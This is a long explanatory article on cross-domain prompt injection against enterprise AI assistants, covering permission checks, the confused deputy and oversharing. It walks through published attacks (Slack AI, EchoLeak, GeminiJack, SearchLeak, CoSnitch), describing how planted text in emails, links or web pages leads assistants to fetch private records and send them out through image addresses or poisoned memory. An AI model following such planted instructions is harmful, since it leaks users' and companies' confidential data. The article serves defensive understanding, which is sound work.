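# Cross-domain prompt injection in enterprise AI assistants: how HR, finance and legal records become reachable, and how access is controlled

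## How an enterprise assistant finds and reads company data

An enterprise assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or Google's Gemini Enterprise, is an AI model that answers questions and does tasks for employees using their company's own data. When an employee asks about payroll or a contract, other software looks up the records and adds their text to the question, because the model did not learn them in training. Companies therefore connect their assistants to mail, shared files, chat, customer systems and sometimes personnel records, and each new connection makes the assistant more useful.

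Each connection also widens a security problem called cross-domain prompt injection. An attacker can plant text in one of these sources, for example by sending an email from outside the company, to steer the assistant into fetching records from another. This can happen even when every permission check works as designed. The problem is easiest to understand by starting with an ordinary request that involves no attack.

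### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a finance manager has a supplier's email open and asks Microsoft Copilot whether the price in it matches the contract. She signed in to her company account that morning, perhaps with a code on her phone as a second proof of identity. Microsoft applies the same sign-in rules to Copilot as to the rest of its office software, so her question is linked to her identity.

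What an assistant can access with that identity depends on its design. Under delegated access, it acts with the rights of the user who asked. Copilot works this way. According to Microsoft, if the finance manager cannot open a file, Copilot cannot open it for her. The alternative is a service account, which belongs to a program and often has wider rights than any single user of that program.

An assistant may read company data with the user's permissions or with those of its own service account, and the two look the same from the chat window. In a forum post, *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, a Google customer described giving a test user only the role needed to open the assistant. The user could not read a sample table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, but could read all of it through the assistant. The customer asked why the user's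 permissions did not carry over to the assistant's service account. This is one person's report of one setup, but it shows how much access can depend on whose permissions the assistant uses.

A connector is the link through which the assistant reads from or writes to one system, such as mail or a personnel database. Microsoft offers two kinds. The first, a synced connector, copies material out of the source system ahead of time. Each copied item includes its text, descriptive data such as a title and web address, and an access control list, which records which people or groups may read or change the item. Google Cloud's custom connectors work in much the same way, converting source records into a standard document format that includes an access control list. Microsoft's second kind, a federated connector, which it still labels a preview, fetches data without copying it when a user asks a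 question, using that user's identity and permissions. Microsoft recommends it for live or sensitive sources that a company can't or shouldn't copy.

The copies go into an index, a structure that software prepares in advance so that a search does not have to open every file. Older indexes match words, while newer ones also match meaning. To do this, the software turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In Microsoft's example, someone is looking for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The search includes related words such as "elated" and "amazed", so it can find the email even if it doesn't contain the word "praise". Our finance manager's question about a price could likewise turn up a clause headed "fee schedule", or a spreadsheet she never knew existed. Before this kind of search, an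 employee usually had to know roughly where a file was in order to read it, but now a loosely worded question is enough.

Copilot keeps a company-wide index built from text files in SharePoint (Microsoft's shared-file service) and from synced connectors. It also keeps a personal index that covers the user's mailbox. Administrators cannot turn this indexing off, but they can exclude particular sites.

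Retrieval is the step that searches company data and puts the matching passages into the model's input. Before the passages reach the model, the search software removes any that the user has no right to read. This is called permission trimming, and Microsoft describes such queries as "security trimmed". Google's assistant can do it too, but for some sources an administrator has to turn it on. In *Configure access controls for custom data sources*, Google Cloud instructs administrators who connect a store of loose files to upload the access lists with the files and mark the store as access-controlled. The customer with the BigQuery table found these instructions afterwards, learned that the table would need an extra column, and called the arrangement "highly inconvenient."

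The text left after trimming enters the context, which is all the text a model receives at one time. For the finance manager, the context might contain standing instructions from the product's developer, her one-line question, the supplier's email, an old invoice and four passages from two contracts. She typed a dozen words, but the model received several pages, most of which she has not seen today and some of which she may never have seen. The gap between what the user has seen and what the model receives grows as assistants do more by themselves. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in such systems, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out that a more autonomous assistant writes its own queries, chooses which sources to combine and retrieves more than it returns, with no person inspecting each step.

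The model then produces text, which is either the answer or a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding software to run a function such as searching again, looking up invoice 4471 or drafting a reply. The software runs the function, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, repeating until the task is done. Many products format these requests according to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard led by the AI company Anthropic. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) describes it as a common interface between models and outside data or tools, so developers don't have to rewrite each link whenever they change models. Microsoft's federated connectors use MCP. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that an assistant often has broader permissions than any single task requires, so one that goes astray at this stage can reach much more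 than the current request calls for.

In the last step, Copilot consults the index again for final processing, then sends the answer back to the application with any command the application should carry out. If the answer draws on a synced connector, the user can click a citation to preview the source item, according to Microsoft. Displaying an answer can also leak data, because the answer may contain a link, or an image that the user's browser loads automatically from an outside address. Microsoft (2025), in an account of its own defenses, lists both among the ways researchers have extracted data from assistants.

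### Instructions that arrive inside the data

The assistant has to take the price from the supplier's email, so it cannot ignore the text. But the email could also contain an instruction to do something else.

This is prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces it to developers joining their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the output as if a solid boundary had separated the two. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types into the chat box to get around the product's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves instructions in something the assistant will read, and may have no access to the assistant itself. In David C's example, a company uses a model to score job applications,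 and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it.

A user who attacks an assistant directly already has whatever rights the assistant is using on that user's behalf. In an indirect attack, the user is a bystander, and the attacker's instructions run "in their session with their credentials", meaning the user's (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024, *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*). Microsoft notes that a plain text document is enough to carry these instructions, which can also arrive through web pages, emails, shared documents or the results of tool calls.

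Such sentences are hard to catch by their wording, which is often innocent. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) discusses an email that asks the recipient to reply with the details of an IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public. The request may be normal from a colleague but an attack from a stranger. The right reading also depends on the user's task. If a document tells its reader to send a finished report somewhere, that instruction is material to summarize when the user asked for a summary, and a legitimate order when the user asked the assistant to carry the document out. Hines and colleagues also describe accidental cases, in which an assistant follows directions that somebody wrote for a human reader with no ill intent. Filters that screen incoming text help, but they face the same ambiguity.

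So the model would have to track where each sentence came from and how much authority that source has. Current models do this poorly because of how they process text. Software first converts the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and lines them up in one sequence. The developer's rules, the finance manager's question and the supplier's email deserve very different levels of trust, but there is no separate channel for commands. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that all three pass through the same layers of the same network.

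Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web form, such as the one for a name, and the database runs them. Developers now prevent this with parameterized queries, which give the database the command and the user's input separately, so that it cannot treat the input as a command. A language model does not receive instructions and input separately in this way. Inside it, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", because the model predicts what comes next from everything so far.

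Developers label each part of the context to show whether it came from the user or a tool, fence off documents with special characters, add warnings, and train models to rank some sources above others. These measures lower the risk, but the model still decides which instructions to follow, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they "do not create a hard security boundary". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a reason. In its measurements of models' internal signals, a passage's style had more influence than its label on which source the model attributed it to.

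It is less clear whether this is permanent. David C thinks prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The term comes from the confused deputy, a program that uses its own or its user's authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The lifecycle survey gives a little more hope, listing designs that might one day let a model learn from untrusted text without that text changing its goals or permissions. The survey presents these designs as research directions, so a company choosing an assistant today has to assume that some planted instructions will get through.

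An injection that reaches the model's context does not necessarily cause harm. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success, which requires the model to follow the planted instruction instead of the user's task. Microsoft also distinguishes injections that change the output from those that harm security. For example, a planted sentence that makes a summary rhyme changes the output without harming security.

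### Two meanings of "cross-domain"

Most of this vocabulary comes from Microsoft, and it has changed over time. Zarfati (2024), in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*, also called indirect attacks "Cross-Domain Prompt Injection Attacks" and said they can occur whenever an application processes information that neither its developer nor its user wrote. Hines and colleagues, also at Microsoft, abbreviated indirect attacks to XPIA and direct ones to UPIA, for "user prompt injection attack". Microsoft's 2025 guidance on MCP kept "cross-domain", but its security documentation for Copilot expands XPIA as "cross-prompt injection attack", as does Nakibly (2025), writing for the company that October. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) still uses the older term, reporting that "cross-domain prompt injection"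 was the most reliable way in during a year of the company's own attack exercises. The programmer and writer Willison (2025) searched for XPIA and found little use of it outside Microsoft's security teams.

In all these uses the domain is the place the text came from. The text crosses from somewhere untrusted into the assistant's instructions.

The term also has a second sense here, in which text from one source steers the assistant into using data from another data domain. A data domain is a body of company records with its own rules on who may see it, such as HR, finance or legal. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes a case that fits both senses. An outsider, Bob, emails an employee, Alice, who asks her assistant to draft a reply. Instructions in Bob's email lead the assistant to search Alice's own data and put a project's confidential revenue figure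 in the draft, which then goes to Bob. The case fits the first sense because Bob's text entered the assistant's context from outside the company, and the second because that text led the assistant from correspondence to financial data.

The crossings can also occur separately. If an outsider's message only distorts the assistant's summary of that message, the attack stays within the mailbox. An insider, a possibility Zarfati also raises, could plant instructions in a document on a shared drive and wait for someone in HR to ask about it. Nothing would then come from outside the company.

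### Why HR, finance and legal records are different

Salary tables, medical notes, unpublished results and legal advice can do more harm than most company files if the wrong colleague reads them. Few people are allowed to read them, and the company has duties to the people they describe, or to investors and courts. Financial results can move a share price until they are published, and confidential legal advice can lose its protection once outsiders have it. For personal data, Lahjouji and Colaco single out two principles of data-protection law, data minimization and purpose limitation, under which an organization should collect, keep and disclose no more than a stated purpose requires. An access control list records who may open a file, but not for what purpose. If an HR officer has permission to read a colleague's sick note to arrange leave, her AI assistant can use the same permission to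 retrieve the note while she drafts a promotion memo.

People also copy these records out of the systems that restrict access to them. For example, someone may export a spreadsheet from a payroll system with strict access rights, email it to two managers and save a copy in a team folder. Microsoft's indexing guide lists payroll, HR and financial information as data for which an administrator might exclude a whole SharePoint site from search. However, that exclusion applies to the company-wide SharePoint index, so a manager who received the spreadsheet by email can still find it by searching. The copy in the team folder may be open to the whole department or company. Security staff call this oversharing, meaning that far more employees can read a file than its owner intended. Indexing doesn't give anyone new permissions, but it makes files that were already shared too widely much easier to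 come across.

Microsoft says that an attacker working through Copilot can reach only what the user can reach. That is a real limit for most employees, but an HR director can open nearly every personnel file in the company and routinely reads applications from strangers, which could contain injected instructions.

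## Why a correct permission check can still release the wrong records

Suppose a company has a salary file and a legal memo. The salary file's access control list names Ana, who runs payroll, Ben, the finance director, and Chen, the chief executive. The memo's list names Ben, Chen and two lawyers, Dev and Eli. Both lists are correct. Ana doesn't need the memo, and Dev and Eli don't need to know anyone's pay.

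Ben asks his AI assistant to summarize the week's mail from suppliers. The assistant uses delegated access, so it has exactly the permissions he has. One message from outside the company contains, among ordinary remarks about deliveries, an instruction to look up salaries, and the model follows it.

| Step | What the software checks | Result | Whose words led to the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben signs in and types his request | Is this Ben? | Yes | Ben's |
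| The assistant reads the supplier mail | May Ben read this mailbox? | Yes | Ben's |
| The assistant searches for salaries | May Ben read the salary file? | Yes | The outside sender's |
| The assistant drafts and sends a reply | May Ben send mail? | Yes | The outside sender's |

None of the checks covers the last column. If Ben had typed a request for salaries himself, the search software would have received the same query with the same identity attached, and it would have been right to answer. He needs that file for his job. A permission check takes a person, an action and an item, and returns yes or no. What caused the request is not among its inputs. *Delegation Without Trust*, a 2026 study of systems in which several AI agents work together, puts the problem briefly: 

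Ben's assistant gains no extra permissions, and *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists such cases separately from attacks in which planted text makes an agent acquire permissions beyond its task.

The example also shows why senior staff matter so much. Ana's assistant cannot reach the memo, and Dev's cannot reach the salaries. The company separates the two data domains by restricting who can read each one, which works until someone with access to both asks a question. Ben's and Chen's assistants can put pay and legal advice into the same context, where one planted instruction could expose either.

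*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant's situation at each step by six things: the user's request, the actions so far, the assistant's memory, the state of the surrounding systems, the sources that have proved their identity, and a map of who may access what. An ordinary permission check uses little more than the map and the user's identity. The framework adds source authorization, a property that holds only if the instruction behind an action came from an authenticated source. Testing for it also requires knowing which part of the context the model was following and who wrote that part. The salary search fails this test because the model was following the supplier's message, which a stranger wrote.

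The first of those facts is hard to get because an assistant keeps no reliable record of which sentence the model was following when it acted, even though mail software can record where a message came from. Siu and colleagues treat a function that identifies that sentence as an ideal. Real software would have to infer it from the workings of a neural network, and might never do so perfectly.

*SudoBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, runs scenarios in pairs to isolate what a permission check misses. In one pair, only the person asking changes, along with that person's rights, so an ordinary access list can tell the two versions apart. In another pair, the user's request, the tool and the document's contents are identical, but the document's author changes from a colleague to an outsider. The agent should follow the document's instructions if a colleague wrote them and refuse if an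 outsider did. An access list can't tell these two versions apart because the user has the same rights in both.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) gives some idea of how much it matters whether a model is told who is making a request. It tested four language models as evaluators of job candidates. An unauthorized user asked them to waive a mandatory qualification and shortlist someone. The models complied 65% of the time when they had no information about where the request came from. Rules tied to the user's role cut this to 6%, as did a flat ban on changing the instructions. This user asked openly, so the figures don't transfer directly to text hidden in Ben's mail. They also measure how often models follow a rule, and relying on a model to follow a rule is weaker protection than having software enforce it.

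### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file where it would write debugging notes. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write to files in the compiler's own directory, where the statistics file was.

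A customer who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to save its debugging notes there. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, which covered the directory containing that file, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

Hardy has trouble finding the culprit. The code that wrote the notes was correct when the programmers wrote it. Refusing every file in the compiler's own directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, while refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concludes that the problem arose because the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer's and its own, and had no way to indicate which one applied to which file.

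Tymshare first added a command that let a program switch between its own authority and the customer's. A request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would then correctly fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. Hardy says that access lists do not solve the problem, but leaves the proof to the reader.

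Much of this also applies to Ben's assistant. A program with authority acts on a target chosen by someone who lacks that authority. The permission check covers only the program's authority, so the request passes without any component malfunctioning. The compiler at Tymshare became dangerous when the company gave it a new permission, and an assistant can become dangerous in the same way when a company adds a connector. Ben's assistant could not have looked up salaries if it had been able to read only supplier mail.

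The comparison is less exact about authority, because the compiler had two authorities and used the wrong one, whereas Ben's assistant has only Ben's. The outside sender supplies only text. If the assistant could search with the sender's authority, it would find no salaries. David C relays a rule of this kind from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This would block the salary search while Ben's assistant was reading suppliers' mail, but it would also block some useful work, such as comparing a supplier's quote with an internal budget that the supplier may not see.

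Hardy's remedy also relies on a separation of tasks within the program that a language model lacks. Tymshare's programmers knew which part of the compiler wrote statistics and which part wrote a customer's notes, so they could give each part the right authority. A model produces its next action from the whole context at once. Even if it held separate tokens for mail and salaries, it could present the salary token because of an instruction in the supplier's message. Capabilities can still help if the surrounding software withholds the salary token during a mail summary, but someone must then work out in advance what a mail summary needs.

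Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, describe other complications. A model chooses actions probabilistically and may discover new tools as it works. The user who asked, the model that picked the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. Surapani and colleagues suggest recording who passed authority to whom and where the content came from, and checking both records before every action. Ben's inbox belongs in both records because he has authority to read it and strangers can write to it.

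David C doubts that developers can fix prompt injection the way they can fix an ordinary confused deputy, so he advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. He adds that if a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may not be suitable for the job.

### Three conditions for stealing data

The outside sender gains nothing from the assistant finding the salary file if only Ben sees the figures. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data. The assistant has access to private data, takes in content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Ben's assistant meets all three because it can read the salary file, takes in the supplier's message, and can send a reply.

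A mail connector can meet all three conditions by itself. An inbox is private, anyone who knows the address can add to it, and the same connector may also send messages. Willison's other example is the official connector for GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. It could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes that exposed that code.

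The conditions can also come from different connectors, so an assistant may meet all three even when an administrator has judged each connector acceptable on its own. For example, an assistant may have a payroll connector that holds private data and takes in nothing from strangers. Adding a web connector, which holds no company secrets, exposes the assistant to strangers' text. The assistant then meets two conditions, and often the third, because a request for a web page can carry data to an outside address.

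The number of possible crossings grows as a company adds connectors. A company with three sources that outsiders can write to and four restricted data domains has twelve possible crossings, one for each pair of source and domain. A fourth such source would add four more.

Willison lists reports from April 2023 to June 2025 of such attacks on 17 products and features made by companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic. One is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot whose discoverers called this kind of crossing a "scope violation". According to Willison, the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. That stops the theft, but private data and strangers' text remain in the same context, so another route out would make the attack possible again.

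Blocking outside addresses would not prevent harm that happens inside the company. Suppose the salary figures end up in Ben's summary, and he pastes it into the notes of a meeting with Dev and Eli without reading to the end. The two lawyers now know what their colleagues earn. Or suppose Eli planted the instruction himself, and it leads the assistant to save the figures in a folder Eli can open. An injected instruction can also do harm without moving any data. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the company interviews someone it would have turned down.

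### Five ways a boundary fails

Ben's case is one of five ways in which records can reach the wrong people, or serve the wrong person's purpose, while the permission software works as designed:

- **An authorized reader has an unauthorized instructor.** Ben may read the salaries, but a stranger's text caused the search.
- **Files are overshared.** The access list itself lets in too many people.
- **A service account has wider rights than the asker.** The software checks the account's rights instead of the employee's.
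- **One agent passes work to another.** The receiving agent may use its own rights without knowing where the request began.
- **An answer reaches a wider audience than its sources allow.** If it draws on both the salary file and the memo, only Ben and Chen should see it.

Oversharing can expose records without an attacker, and much of what companies hear about it comes from vendors that sell tools to fix it. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls it the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot and recommends Microsoft's own scanning product. In HCAMag's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*, a vice-president of ShareGate, which also sells such tools, says that AI exposed the problem but did not create it. Recent findings from government auditors, who have no product to sell, suggest that the problem is real, though they concern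 ordinary file sharing without an AI assistant.

*SharePoint Online Access and Security Controls Need Improvement* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), covers 18,353 SharePoint sites at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS had no record of how 47% of the sites controlled access. Another 52% relied on logs that the IRS did not switch on until October 2024, so for almost three years site administrators could not complete the required reviews of who still needed access.

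The auditors examined 20 sites more closely. Three of them had 479 authorized users in total, and the agency could not justify access for 415 of those users (87%). Seven of the 20 sites contained personal or tax information that did not belong there, and one of the seven held nearly 2,000 tax return files and 725 Social Security numbers. The agency's old system had a tool that scanned for sensitive data, but the agency could not move it to the new system, so staff had to check files by hand on sites that average about 5,000 files each.

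These percentages apply only to the 20 sites, because the auditors chose them by judgment rather than at random. A missing justification also does not prove that access was wrong. Some of the 415 users may well have needed the files, but TIGTA could not determine who had granted them access, when, or whether they still needed it.

The files exposed at the US Department of Veterans Affairs were closer to those in Ben's company. *Improper Sharing of Sensitive Information on Cloud-Based Collaborative Applications* (2025), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), followed a complaint that searching for a colleague's name could return that person's sensitive documents. Investigators confirmed the complaint with their own searches, which found performance evaluations, complete bank account details, and patients' names with their scheduled procedures, all open to any authorized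 employee in the country.

The investigators did not count the exposed files, but they noted that the department had more than 200,000 SharePoint sites. An official told the investigators that the department lacked the staff to police every site. VA OIG closed the last of its six recommendations in March 2026 and marked all six as implemented.

A case in New South Wales, Australia, shows that one setting can cause oversharing on this scale. The state's education department set up Microsoft 365 with default permissions that let staff share files with every user in the organization, according to Information Age's *How two NSW students accessed 2,000 sensitive files*. When staff at one school worked on a document together, they could unknowingly open it to staff and students at all the others. The state has more than 2,200 public schools, according to the Audit Office of NSW's *Security and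 privacy of student information*. Over three months in 2025, two high school students accessed about 2,000 files, some of which recorded other students' mental health diagnoses and family circumstances.

Oversharing also makes planted instructions more dangerous, because it gives an attacker more people to work through. If only Ana, Ben and Chen can open the salary file, an outsider has to get a message to one of their assistants. If someone has saved a copy in a folder open to all 900 employees, the outsider can use any employee's assistant, including those of sales staff who regularly read mail from strangers. Correcting the folder's permissions would bring the number back down to three, but an attacker could still reach the file through Ana, Ben or Chen, who are supposed to have access.

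## Published attacks on assistants that search mail, files and chat

Since August 2024, security companies have published at least six attacks in which an attacker's text steered a commercial assistant toward records the attacker could not read. One targeted Slack's assistant, one targeted Google's, and four targeted Microsoft's Copilot products. The vendors changed their products in response to all six, and nobody has publicly reported a real theft using any of them.

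| Case and product | Where the attacker's text came from | What the user did | Reported to the vendor | Fixed | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | A message in a public channel | Asked a question, then clicked a link | August 14, 2024 | August 2024 | None |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | Asked a question | Early 2025 | By June 2025 | 9.3 |
| GeminiJack, Gemini Enterprise | A shared document, calendar invitation or email | Asked a question | Mid-2025 | By December 2025 | None |
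| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | A link | Clicked it | Date not published | By June 15, 2026 | 6.5 (some reports add a 7.5) |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | A link or a web page | Clicked the link, or asked for a summary of the page | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 | 8.8 |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | Asked a question | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | September 17 to November 15, 2026 | 8.6 for one of three flaws |

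The scores use CVSS, a standard scale for software flaws from 0 to 10. Slack AI and GeminiJack have no score because neither received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of such flaws. Microsoft publishes entries even for flaws in its own cloud services, which customers cannot patch themselves. It describes the purpose of the CoSnitch entry as "further transparency". Copilot may account for four of the six cases partly because Microsoft documents so many flaws and so many researchers study its products.

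### Slack AI and the meaning of "public"

Slack AI answers a user's questions by searching the company's chat messages, including those in private channels the user belongs to and in public channels, which any member of the company's workspace can read without joining. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (2024), by the security company PromptArmor, describes an employee who has saved an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel. An attacker with an account in the same workspace cannot read that channel but can post in a public one. When the employee asks Slack AI for the key, the search finds both the key and the attacker's message. The message causes Slack AI to offer a link with the key inside its address, and clicking the link sends the key to the attacker.

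PromptArmor reported this to Slack on August 14, 2024. Slack replied five days later that the evidence was insufficient and that letting every member of a workspace search its public channels is "intended behavior."

Slack was right about the search: the employee was allowed to read both the public message and her own saved key, so permission trimming correctly left both in the results. PromptArmor's complaint was about what happened once the two were in the same context, which a rule about who may read a public channel does not cover. After PromptArmor published, Slack's owner, Salesforce, said that the attack worked only in very limited circumstances, that it had deployed a patch, and that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data.

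The attacker in this demonstration needed an account, so a real attacker would probably be an employee, a contractor or someone with a stolen login. PromptArmor thought an outsider might be able to carry out the same attack through a file that an employee uploads to Slack, because Slack AI had just begun to read files. PromptArmor had tested before that change, however, and did not demonstrate this version. It also noticed that the assistant's answer cited the private channel but not the attacker's message, so the employee could not have used the citation to trace the link.

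### EchoLeak

EchoLeak removed the need for both the account and the click. Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, disclosed it in June 2025. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the researchers had spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot operates internally. Their attack began with an innocent-looking email from outside the company, which the employee did not have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and the search step retrieved the email, Copilot followed the instructions in it. Such attacks are called zero-click because the victim only has to use the assistant normally.

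The email was in Copilot's context along with whatever else was there at that moment, which could include the conversation so far, other mail, Teams messages, and files from SharePoint and OneDrive (Microsoft's storage for an individual's files). Data from that context then left as part of an image's web address when the employee's browser loaded the image.

Microsoft had three controls along this path. A classifier should have recognized the instructions in the email, a filter should have removed outside links from the answer, and the browser should have loaded images only from approved addresses. Aim got past all three. None of them checked permissions, and Copilot read only what the employee could read.

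SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a score of 9.3 for the flaw and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it. Microsoft also told Fortune that it had fixed the problem before any customer suffered harm.

### What "scope violation" adds

Aim called the failure inside Copilot an "LLM scope violation", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI model these assistants use. It occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In Aim's view, instructions in a stranger's email should not be able to make the model use anything in its context that did not arrive with that email. Aim compared the model to a program on a shared computer that runs with higher rights than the person who starts it and fetches a protected file for them.

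That comparison describes a confused deputy, so most of the idea is Hardy's. But the new term also covers a case that his example doesn't. The compiler at Tymshare had to open the billing file, so the operating system could check a permission, even if it checked the wrong one. A model may have already read the data. Suppose an employee asks Copilot about salaries, then asks about a delivery, and the second question brings in a supplier's email. The salary figures are already in the conversation, so if the email leads the model to repeat them somewhere, the access-control software receives no new request that it could refuse.

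Aim's definition also covers cases where no data leaves the company, such as the salary figures in Ben's summary. The term is a good name for a confused deputy that already has the data, but it doesn't provide a test that software could run to decide what to forbid. A strict rule that outside mail may not affect the use of anything else in the context would block the finance manager's price comparison, so the software would still need the source authorization that Siu and colleagues describe. "Explicit consent" is also hard to define, because the manager never named the contract passages that the search retrieved for her.

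### GeminiJack

Noma Security reported the same weakness in Gemini Enterprise to Google in mid-2025 and published it as GeminiJack that December. Gemini Enterprise searches sources that a company's administrators have connected in advance, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs. Outsiders can put text into all three by sending an email or a calendar invitation or by sharing a document. An employee's ordinary search could then retrieve that text, which led the assistant to look for other company data and put what it found in the address of an externally hosted image.

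Of these scenarios, Noma's is the closest to a finance department. An employee asks an ordinary question about budgets, and the planted text directs the assistant to material on budgets, finance and acquisitions. The expected protection depended on the model, Gemini, treating a retrieved document as material to read.

According to Noma, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and the related Vertex AI Search work with their retrieval and indexing systems, and separated the two products. These changes go deeper than blocking a type of image. But the public description is too short to show whether a stranger's document and a company budget can still enter the same context. They probably can, since customers buy the product to search everything at once.

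### SearchLeak and its disputed score

*SearchLeak* (2026), from Varonis, a company that sells data-security software, describes an attack that placed the attacker's text in a link rather than in a mailbox. The link went to a genuine Microsoft address and opened Copilot's enterprise search with the text already filled in. Copilot treated the text as a request from the employee who had clicked. The link could arrive by email, chat or any other channel. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that anti-phishing tools were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a real Microsoft site.

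This changes which defenses can help. Many measures against indirect injection look for commands inside retrieved documents or label those documents as untrusted. Here the attacker's words arrived in the place reserved for the user's own request, so there was no suspicious document to label. For the permission software, the situation was the same as in Ben's search for salaries.

Two more controls then failed. Microsoft's filter for dangerous output acted too late to stop the browser from loading an image. The list of approved image addresses should have blocked the request, but it included Microsoft's Bing search service, which could pass the data to an outside server.

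Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical", the highest of its four severity labels, but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which counts as medium. The Hacker News reported a score of 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* attributes the gap to a disagreement over whether the victim has to do anything. However, The Next Web found 6.5 in both Microsoft's record and the NVD's. The NVD may have revised its entry between these reports.

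The arithmetic fits Expert Insights' explanation. For a flaw like this one, CVSS adds a score for impact to one for ease of exploitation, then rounds up to one decimal place. The impact score is about 3.60. The ease of exploitation score is about 3.89 if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 2.84 if the victim must act, so the totals are 7.5 and 6.5. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of the public record, lists user interaction as required. Since the employee had to click, 6.5 is correct under CVSS rules.

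Neither number helps a company judge the danger to its payroll files, because CVSS grades a loss of confidentiality only as none, low or high. SearchLeak was already rated "high" for exposing mail and documents in general, so exposing salary records or legal advice could not have raised the rating.

### CoSnitch, and whether it affected companies

CoSnitch also began with a link. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that text in a link should have waited in the chat box until the user sent it, but an undocumented feature made Copilot act on it as soon as the page opened. The researchers say they learned about the feature by questioning Copilot about its own protections. The attacker's text could then make Copilot search services the user had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar, and send the results out by requesting a web page. Varonis reported the attack to Microsoft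 in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on August 18, 2026.

The user had authorized Copilot to read their Gmail, and the design was based on the assumption that the user had started any search of a connected service. Varonis does not blame Gmail or the sign-in system that linked it to Copilot.

The researchers also found an attack that did not need such a link. If a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, text on the page could cause Copilot to save instructions to its memory, which it uses in later conversations. The instructions stayed there until the user deleted them, even if the user changed their password. An attacker's text could therefore affect a search weeks after the page was no longer in Copilot's context.

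Published accounts disagree about which product had the flaw. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) names both Copilot Personal, the consumer product, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies buy. Fame Systems' *CoSnitch* (2026) names only Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis may have added to the confusion, because its article is about Copilot Personal but repeatedly discusses data theft from companies.

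The better evidence suggests that CoSnitch affected only the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft lists one affected product, "Copilot Web". Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026), a government alert, specifies the consumer edition and personal Microsoft accounts. Microsoft also told the news site Dark Reading that the flaw did not affect enterprise customers, according to Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026).

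CoSnitch would still have exposed company data if an employee had connected a work mailbox to a personal Copilot account. The company's own Copilot settings would not have prevented this. Nobody has published such a case.

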